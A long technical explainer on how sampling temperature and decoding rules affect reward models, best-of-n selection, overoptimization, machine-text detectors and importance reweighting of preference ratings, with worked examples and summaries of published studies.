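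The benefit is larger when a service samples several candidates. Without the gate, 15% to 38% of the requests that a model refused under greedy decoding received at least one coherent non-refusal among ten samples at T=2, depending on the model. With the gate, the range was 1.5% to 12%. For these requests, the reward model's scores in a best-of-n system would determine whether the user saw a refusal.

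The gate preserves mistaken refusals as well as justified ones. On harmless requests, models using it answered 0.2 to 8.1 percentage points less often than with ordinary sampling at T=2. When a model would refuse a harmless request under greedy decoding, the gate usually returns that refusal, while ordinary sampling sometimes produces an answer.

The gate also changes the distribution of outputs at deployment. Users receive mostly greedy text when the model refuses and high-temperature text when it answers, a mixture that no single temperature produces. To match the rated responses to these outputs, a developer would have to sample them through the gate too.

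## Best-of-n and the settings used to draw the candidates

Best-of-n returns only the top-scored candidate, so a reward model's mistake about a rare kind of response can reach many users. The temperature used to sample the candidates affects how often such responses appear. Some of the studies below used a fixed reward model to choose among candidates sampled at several temperatures, which is better evidence on settings mismatch than tests of a trained policy alone. But none of them trained reward models on outputs from different temperatures, so how much matching would help can only be inferred.

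### Rare errors among many candidates

Suppose that 1 response in 1,000 is bad but scores above every good response. A user who receives a single sample gets a bad response 0.1% of the time. Best-of-64 returns a bad response whenever at least one of the 64 candidates is bad, which happens with probability

1 − 0.999^64 ≈ 6%

If sampling at a higher temperature makes these responses ten times as common, or 1 in 100, the probability is 1 − 0.99^64, or about 47%.

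A moderate change in temperature can have this effect. Suppose the token that starts the error has a probability of 0.1% at T=1, and one other token has the remaining 99.9%. At T=1.5, the ratio of the first probability to the second rises from about 0.001 to about 0.001^(1/1.5) = 0.01, so the error starts about 1% of the time.

An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the problem. If the reward model misranks only the pairs that contain a bad response, it still ranks about 99.8% of random pairs correctly when 1 response in 1,000 is bad, and about 98% when 1 in 100 is. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, warn that accuracy figures can also mislead if the test responses differ substantially from the ones the policy writes. Their paper is mainly about reinforcement learning, but the warning applies to best-of-n too.

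Raters can correct the error if they see it often enough. If the sampling settings produce 1 bad response in 1,000, about 130 of 65,000 comparisons would pair a bad response with a good one. At lower-temperature settings that produce 1 in 100,000, only one or two would. A developer can also expose such errors by having raters judge best-of-n picks, as Stiennon and colleagues did for some of their comparisons.

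### How far selection moves the outputs

The usual measure of how much best-of-n changes the outputs is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Selection multiplies each response's probability by some factor, and the KL divergence is the average logarithm of that factor over the selected responses. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

To calculate it, let u be the share of the model's responses that score below a given response. Best-of-n multiplies the probability of that response by n·u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected responses gives

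KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives a divergence of 1.8 nats for n=16 and 3.2 for n=64. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treat it as exact in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, but the derivation assumes that no two candidates have the same score. If the model often writes the same response twice, the true divergence is smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. Under greedy decoding, all the candidates are identical and the divergence is zero for any n.

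The formula measures distance from the distribution that produced the candidates, so it doesn't count any difference between that distribution and the one raters saw. The full distance is

KL(selected ‖ rated) = KL(selected ‖ drawn) + E[ log( p_drawn(y) / p_rated(y) ) ]

where the average is over the selected responses. Suppose the rated outputs are 100-token responses sampled at T=1 in the three-token example, and that the scores have nothing to do with which tokens appear. Drawing the candidates at T=1.5 then adds 2.1 nats and drawing them at T=0.7 adds 2.3, both more than best-of-16 contributes. If the reward model favours responses that contain the third token, the addition at T=1.5 is larger still, because each third token adds 0.45 nats.

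A nat of divergence from a temperature change isn't necessarily as harmful as a nat from selection. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases the divergence without affecting quality. Selection favors outputs with high scores, even when those scores are mistaken.

### Overoptimization as n grows

Gao and colleagues measured how this affects quality. They used a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs of responses from the policy, then trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They used each smaller model to select the best of n responses from a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and scored the selected response with the gold reward model.

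As n grew, the gold score rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller reward model's own score kept rising. The gold score followed a simple curve:

R(d) = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The team chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it also predicted results up to n=60,000, where the KL divergence is about 10 nats. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. If the peak is at n=16, for example, the gain is gone by about n=4,200.

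Larger reward models and those trained on more data reached higher gold scores. Reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. All the models belonged to the GPT-3 family, so the value of n at which their scores peaked is weak evidence of where scores would peak for current systems.

Gao and colleagues didn't vary the temperature. The labeled pairs came from the policy itself, so their results show that overoptimization can happen without a deliberate change of settings. A mismatch in settings would presumably make overoptimization start at a smaller n, but they didn't test this.

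### What hotter candidates can add

Higher temperatures have an advantage to set against these risks, since candidates that differ more may include a better best one. If true quality follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, the best of n candidates has an average quality of

μ + m_n · s

where m_n is 1.03 for n=4, 1.77 for n=16 and 2.34 for n=64. Suppose that a higher temperature lowers the mean by 0.5 but raises the standard deviation from 1 to 1.3. The hotter candidates then give a result 0.19 worse at n=4, about the same at n=16 and 0.20 better at n=64.

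This assumes that the reward model always gives the best candidate the highest score. Gao and colleagues analyse a simple alternative, in which the score equals true quality X plus independent noise Z. If both are normally distributed, only a fraction Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z)) of a candidate's lead in score reflects a lead in quality.

In the example with n=64, suppose first that the noise has a variance of 1 at both temperatures. Selection then raises average quality by 1.7 at the lower temperature. At the higher temperature, the net gain is 1.9 after subtracting the fall in the mean, so the hotter candidates are still better. But if the noise variance rises to 4 at the higher temperature, the net gain is only 1.2. A reward model trained on colder outputs might well make larger errors on hotter ones, which could cancel the benefit of more varied candidates.

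Independent noise of this kind can't explain why gold scores eventually fell, because a higher score from the reward model would still mean higher expected quality. Gao and colleagues conclude that the reward models must also have made other kinds of error. Greatly overrating certain rare responses would be one example.

### When software can check the answers

Much of the research on candidate temperature uses mathematics and coding problems, for which software can check each answer. Researchers often report pass@n, the share of problems for which at least one of n answers is correct. Best-of-n would achieve this score with a perfect reward model, so pass@n measures the value of varied candidates but not the errors a learned reward model makes when choosing among them.

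Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show that the number of samples doesn't change the best temperature for a single problem. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^n

This increases with p for every n, so the temperature that is best for one attempt is also best for 100.

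The best temperature for a set of problems can still change with n. Suppose an easy problem has a success rate of 80% at a low temperature and 60% at a high one, while a hard problem has rates of 0.5% and 2%.

| Samples per problem | Average solved, low temperature | Average solved, high temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 31% |
| 4 | 51% | 53% |
| 64 | 64% | 86% |

The low temperature is always better for the easy problem and the high temperature for the hard one. But with 64 samples the model almost always solves the easy problem at either temperature, so only the hard one affects the choice of temperature. Slocum and colleagues found that the best temperature tends to be higher for harder problems, until the text starts to degrade.

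Sampling at a higher temperature also produces fewer repeated answers, which helps because repeating a wrong answer doesn't improve pass@n. When Slocum and colleagues sampled 128 times per problem, 30% to 40% of the solutions had the same final answer as an earlier sample.

If the best temperature differs between problems, a developer might do better by sampling at several temperatures. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz tested this in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026), using four open-weight models on coding, mathematics and reasoning about other people's beliefs. For each question they typically took 1,500 samples at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, from 0.075 to 4.2. The best possible mixture of temperatures beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some sample sizes. But a single temperature chosen to suit the number of samples recovered most of that gain.

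One of their two reasons is that splitting the samples between temperatures leaves fewer useful ones for each problem. Suppose two problems have different best temperatures and a developer draws half of n samples at each temperature. Each problem then gets only n/2 useful samples. If success rates are small, using one compromise temperature for all n samples is better unless it cuts the success rate on each problem by more than half.

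The other reason is that most problems hardly affect the choice. With 100 samples, a model at any sensible temperature almost always solves a problem that needs about two attempts and almost never solves one that needs 100,000. The choice depends mainly on problems that need roughly as many attempts as the developer can draw. The hardest of these need about twenty times as many attempts as the easiest.

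This makes the chosen temperature transfer well to sets of problems with a different mix of difficulty. Orly and colleagues chose temperatures using randomly distorted mixes and tested them on the original mix. When the KL divergence between the two mixes was between 1 and 2, performance fell by less than 10% in 99% of cases. Even when the divergence was above 3, performance fell by less than 10% in about 90% of cases.

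The two papers are therefore consistent. Slocum and colleagues' result is for a single problem as n changes. Orly and colleagues use a mixed set, where changing n also changes which problems are still in doubt, and they tune the temperature for those problems.

### When a learned reward model chooses

The single-problem result no longer holds if the reward model makes mistakes. Suppose that, on one problem, 20% of answers are correct at a low temperature and 30% at a high one. A few wrong answers score above every correct answer, and these make up 0.1% of answers at the low temperature and 1% at the high one. If p is the share of correct answers and e the share of overrated wrong ones, best-of-n returns a correct answer with probability

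(1 − e)^n − (1 − e − p)^n

This is the chance that the candidates include at least one correct answer and no overrated one.

| Candidates | Perfect checker, low temperature | Perfect checker, high temperature | Learned reward model, low temperature | Learned reward model, high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 30% | 20% | 30% |
| 4 | 59% | 76% | 59% | 73% |
| 16 | 97% | 99.7% | 96% | 85% |
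| 64 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 94% | 53% |

With a perfect checker, the high temperature is never worse, but with the learned reward model, the low temperature is better with ten or more candidates. The best number of candidates is 24 at the low temperature and 10 at the high one. A developer who tuned the temperature using pass@n would choose the high temperature and, with 64 candidates, get a wrong answer almost half the time.

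Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) found the same contrast in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. They sampled answers to competition mathematics problems from Gemma 2B, a small model. With a perfect checker, the best temperature rose with the number of candidates. With a learned verifier, a reward model that predicts whether an answer is correct, lower temperatures generally did better. Accuracy with this verifier also tended to fall as the number of candidates grew, and it fell faster at high temperatures, although adding candidates helped at very low temperatures.

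Chow and colleagues suggest that high temperatures produce more bad answers and that the verifier sometimes mistakes one for the best. *Fixing the Broken Compass* found the same pattern with fixed reward models. A 9-billion-parameter version of the experiment, with a larger model and verifier, showed less overoptimization.

Choosing among samples with the verifier achieved only about an eighth of the possible improvement over a single sample. At T=1, Gemma 2B answered 22% of problems correctly with one sample. With 32 samples per problem, at least one was correct for 60% of problems, but the verifier's choice was correct for only 26.8%.

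Some of the verifier's mistakes at high temperatures may come from a difference in models rather than a difference in settings. The verifier learned from answers written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a larger model, and these would have differed from Gemma's candidates even at the same temperature. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have needed another verifier trained on Gemma's own high-temperature answers.

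### Training a model for best-of-n at one temperature

Chow and colleagues also changed the policy instead of the verifier. They used reinforcement learning to train Gemma 2B to do well when the verifier chose among 32 candidates sampled at T=1. Best-of-32 accuracy rose from 26.8% to 30.8%.

The trained model beat the original at all three temperatures tested: 0.1, 1.0 and 1.5. Both models lost accuracy as the temperature rose, but the trained model lost less. The benefit of training at T=1 therefore carried over to other temperatures, at least for this task and verifier.

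The gain seems to come mostly from better candidates, not from better choices by the verifier. Training raised the model's single-sample accuracy from 22% to 26%, about as much as it raised best-of-32 accuracy. In both models, choosing with the verifier added about 5 percentage points over taking one sample.

Changing the scorer mattered more. When the verifier chose among answers at test time, versions trained for true correctness without the verifier still improved on the original model, but they did substantially worse than the version trained with it. A developer who tunes a policy for best-of-n should therefore retest it after replacing the reward model, even if the temperature stays the same.

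Research comparisons can also mix best-of-n with other decoding rules. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) evaluated reward models with best-of-n but evaluated the trained policies with greedy decoding. The policies improved less than the best-of-n results did, and the different decoding rules could explain some of that gap. They also found that reward models used in best-of-n benefited more from adding varied prompts to the training data than from adding varied responses.

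### Selection temperature

A softer rule than best-of-n chooses a candidate at random but favours high scores, returning candidate i with probability

exp(r_i / T_s) / Σ_j exp(r_j / T_s)

Here r_i is the candidate's score and T_s is the selection temperature. T_s has the same mathematical form as sampling temperature, but it is applied to finished responses, so it doesn't affect which candidates the model writes. At T_s=0 the rule becomes best-of-n, and at very high values the scores have almost no effect on which candidate is selected.

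Suppose 63 good candidates have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and one bad candidate has a score of 4. Best-of-64 always returns the bad one. Selecting at a temperature of 1 returns it about 35% of the time, and at a temperature of 2 about 9%. However, a higher selection temperature also favors the best of the good responses less strongly. If all 64 candidates are good, the average score of the chosen one falls from 2.3 under best-of-64 to about 1 at a selection temperature of 1 and 0.5 at a selection temperature of 2.

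Halder and Pehlevan (2026), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied this trade-off in a simplified model where the candidates are numerical predictions and the reward is a possibly mistaken measure of their accuracy. If the reward is close to the truth, drawing more candidates always reduces the error. If the reward is far enough from the truth, there is a best number of candidates, beyond which the error can grow. The best selection temperature is higher when the reward is less accurate.

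Halder and Pehlevan saw a similar pattern with language models. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered school mathematics problems, and Mistral-7B-Instruct scored the answers. A more detailed prompt made Mistral a better judge and lowered the best selection temperature, while the best number of candidates stayed about the same. With a much more accurate reward model that checked each step of the reasoning, best-of-n kept improving almost steadily as candidates were added. They describe these experiments as qualitative support for the theory.

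If the reward model is less accurate on candidates sampled at a higher temperature, the paper's theory suggests raising the selection temperature too. This is an inference, because the experiments changed the judge but not the sampling temperature.

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, adjust the influence of the language model and the reward model together. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". With one language model p and one reward model r, its target distribution is

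π(y) ∝ p(y)^α · exp( β r(y) )

The weight α acts as an inverse temperature on whole responses, so α=2 corresponds to T=0.5. The weight β controls the influence of the reward and is the inverse of the selection temperature. To set both weights, the developer collects gold rewards for candidates on a few prompts and finds the weights that give the highest average gold reward.

The team tested this on multiple-choice science questions with LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that reads images as well as text. They used an artificial reward model whose accuracy they could set, and calibrated the weights on 200 questions. LLaVA alone answered 63.4% of questions correctly when sampled at its original temperature and 66.1% under greedy decoding. The calibrated combination generally did better than either LLaVA or the reward model alone. When the reward model was only moderately accurate, calibration raised α,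 which gave more weight to answers to which LLaVA assigned high probability. When the reward model was less accurate than random guessing, calibration made β negative, so a high reward score counted against an answer.

These results don't show how well SLOP would correct a reward model trained on human ratings. The team chose the artificial reward model's error rate, and in a second experiment, on school mathematics, the scores came from the probabilities that four language models gave each answer. For open-ended responses, people would probably have to supply the gold rewards, and they would need to rate candidates sampled at the deployment settings.

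SLOP could sample exactly from its target in the science experiment because there were only five possible answers. For longer responses, it draws candidates from the unchanged language model and then chooses among them with weights proportional to

exp( (α − 1) log p(y) + β r(y) )

Setting α=2 therefore favours the more probable candidates but doesn't draw new ones at T=0.5. In the three-token example, a typical 100-token response at T=0.5 contains the third token about twice. If the developer draws 64 candidates at T=1, there is only about a 12% chance that any of them contains it two or fewer times, so SLOP usually has no such response to choose.

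## How decoding rules change what raters and classifiers notice

Each decoding rule produces its own mix of faults, and raters can only penalize the faults they see. A reward model trained on raters' choices between outputs from one rule may rely on cues that work only for text from that rule. Studies of decoding have measured these faults, and studies of detectors, which are classifiers that try to tell machine-written text from human writing, have measured how well learned cues carry over from one rule to another. None of these studies tested a reward model, so they provide only indirect evidence about mismatched settings.

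### Repetition and incoherence in GPT-2 text

Holtzman and colleagues had GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, continue web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times. They also measured perplexity, which is one divided by the model's typical probability for each token, so a perplexity of 10 means a typical probability of about 10%.

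| Source of text | Repetitive | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.7% | 1.5 |
| Beam search, 16 candidates | 28.9% | 1.5 |
| Top-k 40 at T=0.7 | 8.9% | 3.5 |
| T=0.9 | 0.7% | 10.3 |
| Top-p 0.95 | 0.4% | 13.1 |
| T=1, no truncation | 0.2% | 22.7 |
| Human writing | 0.3% | 12.4 |

Beam search, which extends several partial texts at once and keeps the most probable ones, produced text far more predictable than human writing, as did greedy decoding. Once a phrase starts looping, the loop persists because each repetition makes the next one more probable. Unrestricted sampling almost never produced loops, but its text was much less predictable than human writing and often incoherent. One continuation about stranded whales included the invented word "umidauda".

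The researchers also had 20 people rate how typical each of 200 passages per rule seemed. They combined these ratings with the model's probabilities to score how hard the text is to tell from human writing. Top-p at 0.95 scored 0.97, unrestricted sampling 0.67 and top-k 40 0.19. The combined score doesn't show what people alone preferred. In a first attempt, top-k and top-p both scored nearly 0 even though people favoured them, because truncation gives most tokens a probability of exactly zero, so the researchers mixed in 10% of the unrestricted distribution to get usable scores.

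### Human ratings of more and less probable text

Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020) asked people directly about quality in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*. They used GPT-2 Large to write 30-token continuations of 48 prompts under 20 combinations of decoding rule and setting. About 140 crowdworkers who had passed a qualifying test rated nearly 10,000 continuations on a five-point scale, which gave more than 38,000 paired ratings.

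In a separate test of 100 continuations chosen to cover a wide range of probabilities, quality rose with probability up to a point and then fell. Zhang and colleagues call this the likelihood trap. The turning point was a log probability of about −58 for the whole continuation, or a typical token probability of 14%. Very improbable continuations were nonsense, and very probable ones often repeated the prompt.

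Unrestricted samples passed the turning point less than 0.5% of the time, but samples from colder settings pass it routinely. At the perplexities in the table above, a 30-token greedy continuation would have a log probability of about −12, and one sampled with top-k 40 at T=0.7 would have a log probability of about −37. Raters who saw only unrestricted samples from GPT-2 would therefore have learned almost nothing about the text that greedy decoding produces.

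In the main comparison, however, less random settings generally received higher ratings, and unrestricted sampling received the lowest. Thirty tokens may be too few for many loops to develop. The turning point can't serve as a fixed limit, because almost no samples passed it for some prompts and nearly half did for others.

At equally high levels of randomness, people rated all the standard rules about the same. At low levels they preferred top-p to top-k, and top-k to temperature alone. In another test, Zhang and colleagues paired continuations with the same total probability. People still preferred those sampled at T=0.7 to those sampled without restriction, so raters were responding to something that total probability doesn't capture. This may be because an unrestricted sample can contain a single absurd word among otherwise predictable ones.

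Raters often disagreed, scoring 0.20 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same value when they repeated the ratings with different people, so the overall preferences were stable even though individual judgments varied.

### The dispute over min-p

Comparisons between decoding rules can easily go wrong, as a dispute over min-p sampling shows. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least p times that of the most likely token. In the three-token example, a min-p of 0.2 sets the threshold at 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 and removes the third token, while a min-p of 0.05 keeps all three.

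Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Turning Up the Heat*, had people score the quality and diversity of text generated at temperatures of 1, 2 and 3, each with a low-diversity and a high-diversity setting. They concluded that min-p "consistently scored higher" than top-p in all settings. The paper was among the highest-rated submissions to ICLR 2025, a major machine-learning conference.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, reanalysed the published data and disagreed. Nguyen and colleagues had left out the participants' scores for text sampled with temperature alone, which made up a third of the total. They had also pooled all the settings into one statistical test, including a low-diversity condition with top-p at 0.1. That setting is close to greedy decoding, because it keeps only the top token wherever that token has a probability of at least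 10%. Including this poor setting lowered the average for top-p as a whole.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran 12 tests on scores from 53 people in the high-diversity setting. Min-p was significantly better in five tests at the 5% level, but in only one after a correction for running 12 tests. That test compared the quality of min-p with that of temperature-only sampling at T=3.

Nguyen and colleagues then ran a second human study with different participants, texts, instructions and settings. They also changed the software to apply temperature before truncation instead of after. This order lets top-p admit many more tokens at high temperatures, which may have favoured min-p. Min-p beat the other rules in some conditions at T=2 and T=3, but it scored lower there than at lower temperatures, so a developer looking for the best text would have had no reason to use those conditions.

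Schaeffer (2025), in a blog post also called *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, recalls what prompted the reanalysis. A Stanford doctoral student had spent three months trying to improve on min-p and came to feel that he could make any sampling method win by choosing which results to present. Newer proposals still use min-p as a baseline, and *Top-H Decoding* claims to improve on it by "up to 25.63%" on creative writing.

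The dispute also shows a risk in testing for a settings mismatch. If a developer compares a reward model on outputs from two decoding rules and chooses a bad setting for one, they may mistake the effect of that setting for a general weakness of the rule.

### Detectors trained on one rule and tested on another

In *Automatic Detection of Generated Text is Easiest when Humans are Fooled*, Ippolito, Callison-Burch and colleagues (2019) ran a kind of transfer test that is missing for reward models. They sampled text from GPT-2 Large in three ways: top-k 40, top-p 0.96 and no truncation. For each rule, they fine-tuned the language model BERT to distinguish 250,000 of these samples from 250,000 excerpts of human-written web text. They then tested each detector on all three kinds of sample. The table gives accuracy on excerpts of 192 tokens, where guessing would score 50%.

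| Detector trained on | Tested on top-k | Tested on top-p | Tested on untruncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 90.1% | 57.1% | 43.8% |
| Top-p | 79.1% | 81.3% | 78.4% |
| Untruncated | 47.8% | 63.7% | 81.7% |
| Equal mix of all three | 88.7% | 74.2% | 72.2% |

In every column, the detector trained on text from the same decoding rule did best. The detector trained on top-k text did worse than guessing on untruncated text, and vice versa. The detector trained on top-p, the middle setting, did well on both. The mixed detector avoided the worst failures but scored 7 to 10 points lower than the matched detectors on top-p and untruncated text.

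Top-k sampling leaves cues that are easy to find. When GPT-2 started without a prompt, 80% of the first tokens it sampled under top-k came from the 500 most common ones. In human writing, the same share was spread across at least 1,100 different tokens. A detector trained on top-k samples could therefore identify them about 90% of the time from just two tokens. When GPT-2 was given a single word of human text to start from, accuracy fell to about 65%.

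University students, trained on ten examples, correctly identified top-k text 64% of the time, untruncated text 71% and top-p text 77%. BERT's figures were 88%, 79% and 81%, so top-k text was the hardest for people and the easiest for the detector. Ippolito and colleagues explain that people catch contradictions and changes of topic but overlook a slight excess of common words, while classifiers do the reverse. The human figures are imprecise because the students made only about 80 judgments of machine-written text per rule.

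Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida (2025), in *How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts*, repeated the experiment with a newer model and many more settings. They had Llama-3.2-3B write counterparts to 2,000 human texts under 37 decoding settings, then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on the texts from each setting. Some settings used a repetition penalty, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. The table gives accuracy averaged over the settings in each group.

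| Detector trained on | T below 1 | T=1 | T above 1 | Top-p | Repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T below 1 | 95% | 79% | 63% | 94% | 68% |
| T=1 | 88% | 96% | 99% | 87% | 99% |
| T above 1 | 52% | 61% | 95% | 52% | 88% |
| Top-p | 93% | 77% | 61% | 93% | 65% |
| Repetition penalty | 57% | 70% | 98% | 57% | 96% |
| Mix of all settings | 96% | 95% | 98% | 96% | 98% |

Detectors trained on low-temperature text did poorly on high-temperature text, and those trained on high-temperature text were close to chance on low-temperature text. The detector trained on a middle setting, here T=1 without truncation, again transferred best. It also reached 92% on top-k text, where Ippolito and colleagues' detector trained on untruncated text had scored below 50%. The studies used different generators, classifiers and values of k, so there's no single explanation for the difference.

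Training on a mix of all the decoding settings nearly removed the problem without lowering accuracy. But the mixed detector was still not robust to other changes. Its average accuracy dropped to 72% when Dubois and colleagues replaced the human-written news articles in the test with articles from another source.

### Other detectors and newer models

Even detectors that weren't trained on labeled examples can fail at new sampling settings. Binoculars uses two related language models to measure how surprising a text is, and assumes that human writing is more surprising than machine writing. Dubois and colleagues scored it by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random machine-written text as more machine-like than a random human one. Binoculars scored 0.99 at T=0.7 and 0.94 at T=0.9, but only 0.02 at T=1.1. It still separated the two kinds of text at T=1.1 but ranked them in the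 wrong order, because the machine text was more surprising than human writing, with a perplexity of 612 compared with 14 for human writing.

In *RAID*, Dugan, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested 12 detectors, including four commercial ones, on text from 11 models. They generated text from each model with greedy decoding and with unrestricted sampling, and also used a repetition penalty with the open models. They set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged about 5% of human texts. Detectors generally did better on greedy text than on sampled text, and adding the penalty lowered accuracy by up to 38 points. On news articles, the detector Binoculars caught all of the greedy text from GPT-4 but only 0.1% of the text sampled from Mistral-7B with the penalty. Both the model and the settings differ between those two results, so the decoding rule can't account for the whole gap.

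Which decoding rule is easiest to detect also depends on the cue a detector uses. *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025) reports results for a simple detector that uses only the text's probability. On news summaries by Gemma-7B, its AUROC was 0.88 at T=0.7, 0.67 with top-p 0.96 and 0.56 with top-k 40. Top-k text was the hardest of the three for this detector, although it had been the easiest for BERT. On stories by GPT-5-chat, the same detector scored 0.67 at T=0.7 and 0.57 with top-p, so settings still mattered for a much stronger model.

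Decoding settings affect several recent detectors less. In *Diversity Boosts AI-Generated Text Detection* (2025), the DivEye detector caught between 93% and 97% of Llama-3.1-8B's texts at five top-p values from 0.1 to 0.95. With 100 texts per value, differences that small could be chance. *On the Salience of Low-Probability Tokens for AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that older detectors got worse on GPT-5's text as a penalty on frequent tokens increased, while its own detectors stayed fairly stable. In *WaveDetect* (2026), Binoculars' scores on RAID ranged from 0.46 to 0.90 depending on the decoding settings, compared with 0.96 to 0.99 for the better version of the paper's own detector. All three papers present new detectors, so their comparisons need the same caution as the min-p results. Still, they suggest that a classifier can avoid depending on cues specific to one decoding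 rule.

### What carries over to reward models

Trained detectors and reward models are both usually pretrained language models fine-tuned to turn a text into a number, and both learn whatever cues reduce their errors on the training texts. The transfer tests show that decoding rules leave cues strong enough for such a classifier to depend on, and that the classifier can fail when the rule changes. This supports the earlier predictions of failure when the sampling temperature at deployment is higher or lower than it was for the rated outputs.

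The size of the detectors' failures doesn't carry over to reward models, because a detector is built to find traces of the generator, while a reward model is trained to predict quality. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors that used only the predictability of a text and the variety of its wording. They averaged an AUROC of about 0.97 across six open models and 59 decoding settings. But on 300 texts that people had rated for quality, the correlation between the ratings and the detector's estimate of how likely the text was to be machine-written was 0.10, which could be due to chance. A cue that works very well for detection may therefore be nearly useless for predicting what raters prefer.

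Reward models are also partly protected from changes in sampling settings because developers use them to compare responses. In Ippolito and colleagues' study, the detector trained on untruncated samples gave top-k test excerpts an average probability of only 7% of being machine-written, although half of them were, so much of its failure was a general shift towards "human". If a change of temperature moves all of a reward model's scores up or down by the same amount, the shift cancels out when developers compare the scores of two responses sampled at the same settings. It doesn't cancel out when the settings differ, as with a refusal decoded greedily and an answer sampled at high temperature.

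A cue that reverses direction is more dangerous, because it changes the ranking of responses sampled at the same settings. A reward model might learn from high-temperature samples that more predictable text is better, but in Zhang and colleagues' ratings that was true only up to the turning point. At a low enough temperature, such a model would favour the more repetitive of two responses, much as Binoculars ranked texts in the wrong order above T=1. None of these studies tested whether reward models learn this cue.

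The analogy is closest when the two responses in a rated pair come from different sources. If raters prefer the human-written response in 70% of pairs that contain one, a reward model that has learned only to recognise human writing will agree with them on 70% of those pairs. That is close to the 72% agreement among Stiennon and colleagues' labelers, so the reward model would look accurate. It would do no better than guessing between two responses sampled from the same policy, and a developer who tests only on mixed pairs could miss this. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward models on many pairs that included a human-written summary, but the models also did much better than guessing on pairs from a single model, so they had learned more than how to recognise human writing.

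## Reweighting old ratings to fit new settings

A developer who changes the deployment settings can keep the old ratings and count some more heavily, so that the rated pairs resemble the new outputs on average. This is importance weighting, a standard remedy for covariate shift. In principle it can correct for a change of temperature, but the amount of usable data shrinks exponentially as responses get longer. The main experiment on reward models used it to correct for drift in the policy's parameters, so the evidence on sampling settings is indirect.

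### The weight for a pair of responses

Suppose raters preferred response a to response b, and the developer drew both independently from the rating distribution. The probability of getting this rating is the probability of the prompt, times the probabilities of the two responses, times the probability that raters prefer a to b. Only the probabilities of the responses depend on the sampling settings. The other factors cancel when the developer divides the pair's probability at deployment by its probability in the ratings:

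w(a, b) = [ p_deployed(a) · p_deployed(b) ] / [ p_rated(a) · p_rated(b) ]

The developer multiplies each pair's loss by this weight before averaging. With unlimited ratings, the weighted average equals the average loss on pairs of deployed outputs.

If only the temperature changes, the developer can calculate the weight from the model's token probabilities. Suppose the rated outputs came from untruncated sampling at T=1 and the deployed ones will come from temperature T. Let p_t be the probability at T=1 of the token chosen at position t, and p_{t,j} the probability of any token j at that position. The weight of one response is then

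w(y) = Π_t p_t^(1/T − 1) / Z_t, where Z_t = Σ_j p_{t,j}^(1/T)

The sum Z_t covers the whole vocabulary, so it can't be computed from a log that holds only the chosen tokens' probabilities. A developer who still has the model can get the missing values by running it over the stored responses again, without collecting new ratings.

### How much data survives a change of temperature

In the three-token example, moving from T=1 to T=0.7 gives the three tokens weights of 1.15, 0.85 and 0.53. A typical 100-token response at T=1 contains them 60, 30 and 10 times and has a weight of about 0.075. A typical response at T=0.7 contains them about 69, 26 and 5 times and has a weight of about 11.5, so it counts about 150 times as much as the T=1 response.

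When a few responses have most of the weight, the average depends on those few. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted responses that would give an equally precise average. For n responses it is about n / E[w²], where E[w²] is the second moment of the weights. At one position,

E[w²] = 0.69²/0.6 + 0.256²/0.3 + 0.053²/0.1 ≈ 1.042

The second moments of independent positions multiply, so the second moment for a 100-token output is 1.042^100, or about 59 using the unrounded per-token figure. For a pair of such outputs it is 59², or about 3,500.

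| Change of temperature | Second moment per token | Effective share of 100-token responses | Effective share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| T=1 to T=0.9 | 1.004 | 70% | 49% |
| T=1 to T=0.7 | 1.042 | 1/59 | 1/3,500 |
| T=0.7 to T=1 | 1.060 | 1/340 | 1/114,000 |
| T=1 to T=0.5 | 1.153 | 1/1.5 million | 1/2.4 trillion |

If 65,000 comparisons collected at temperature T=1 were reweighted to fit T=0.7, they would be about as informative as 19 comparisons collected at T=0.7. Reweighting them to fit T=0.9 would keep the equivalent of about half. Reweighting from T=0.7 to T=1 loses more information than the reverse, because responses full of improbable tokens are rare in the ratings and need very large weights.

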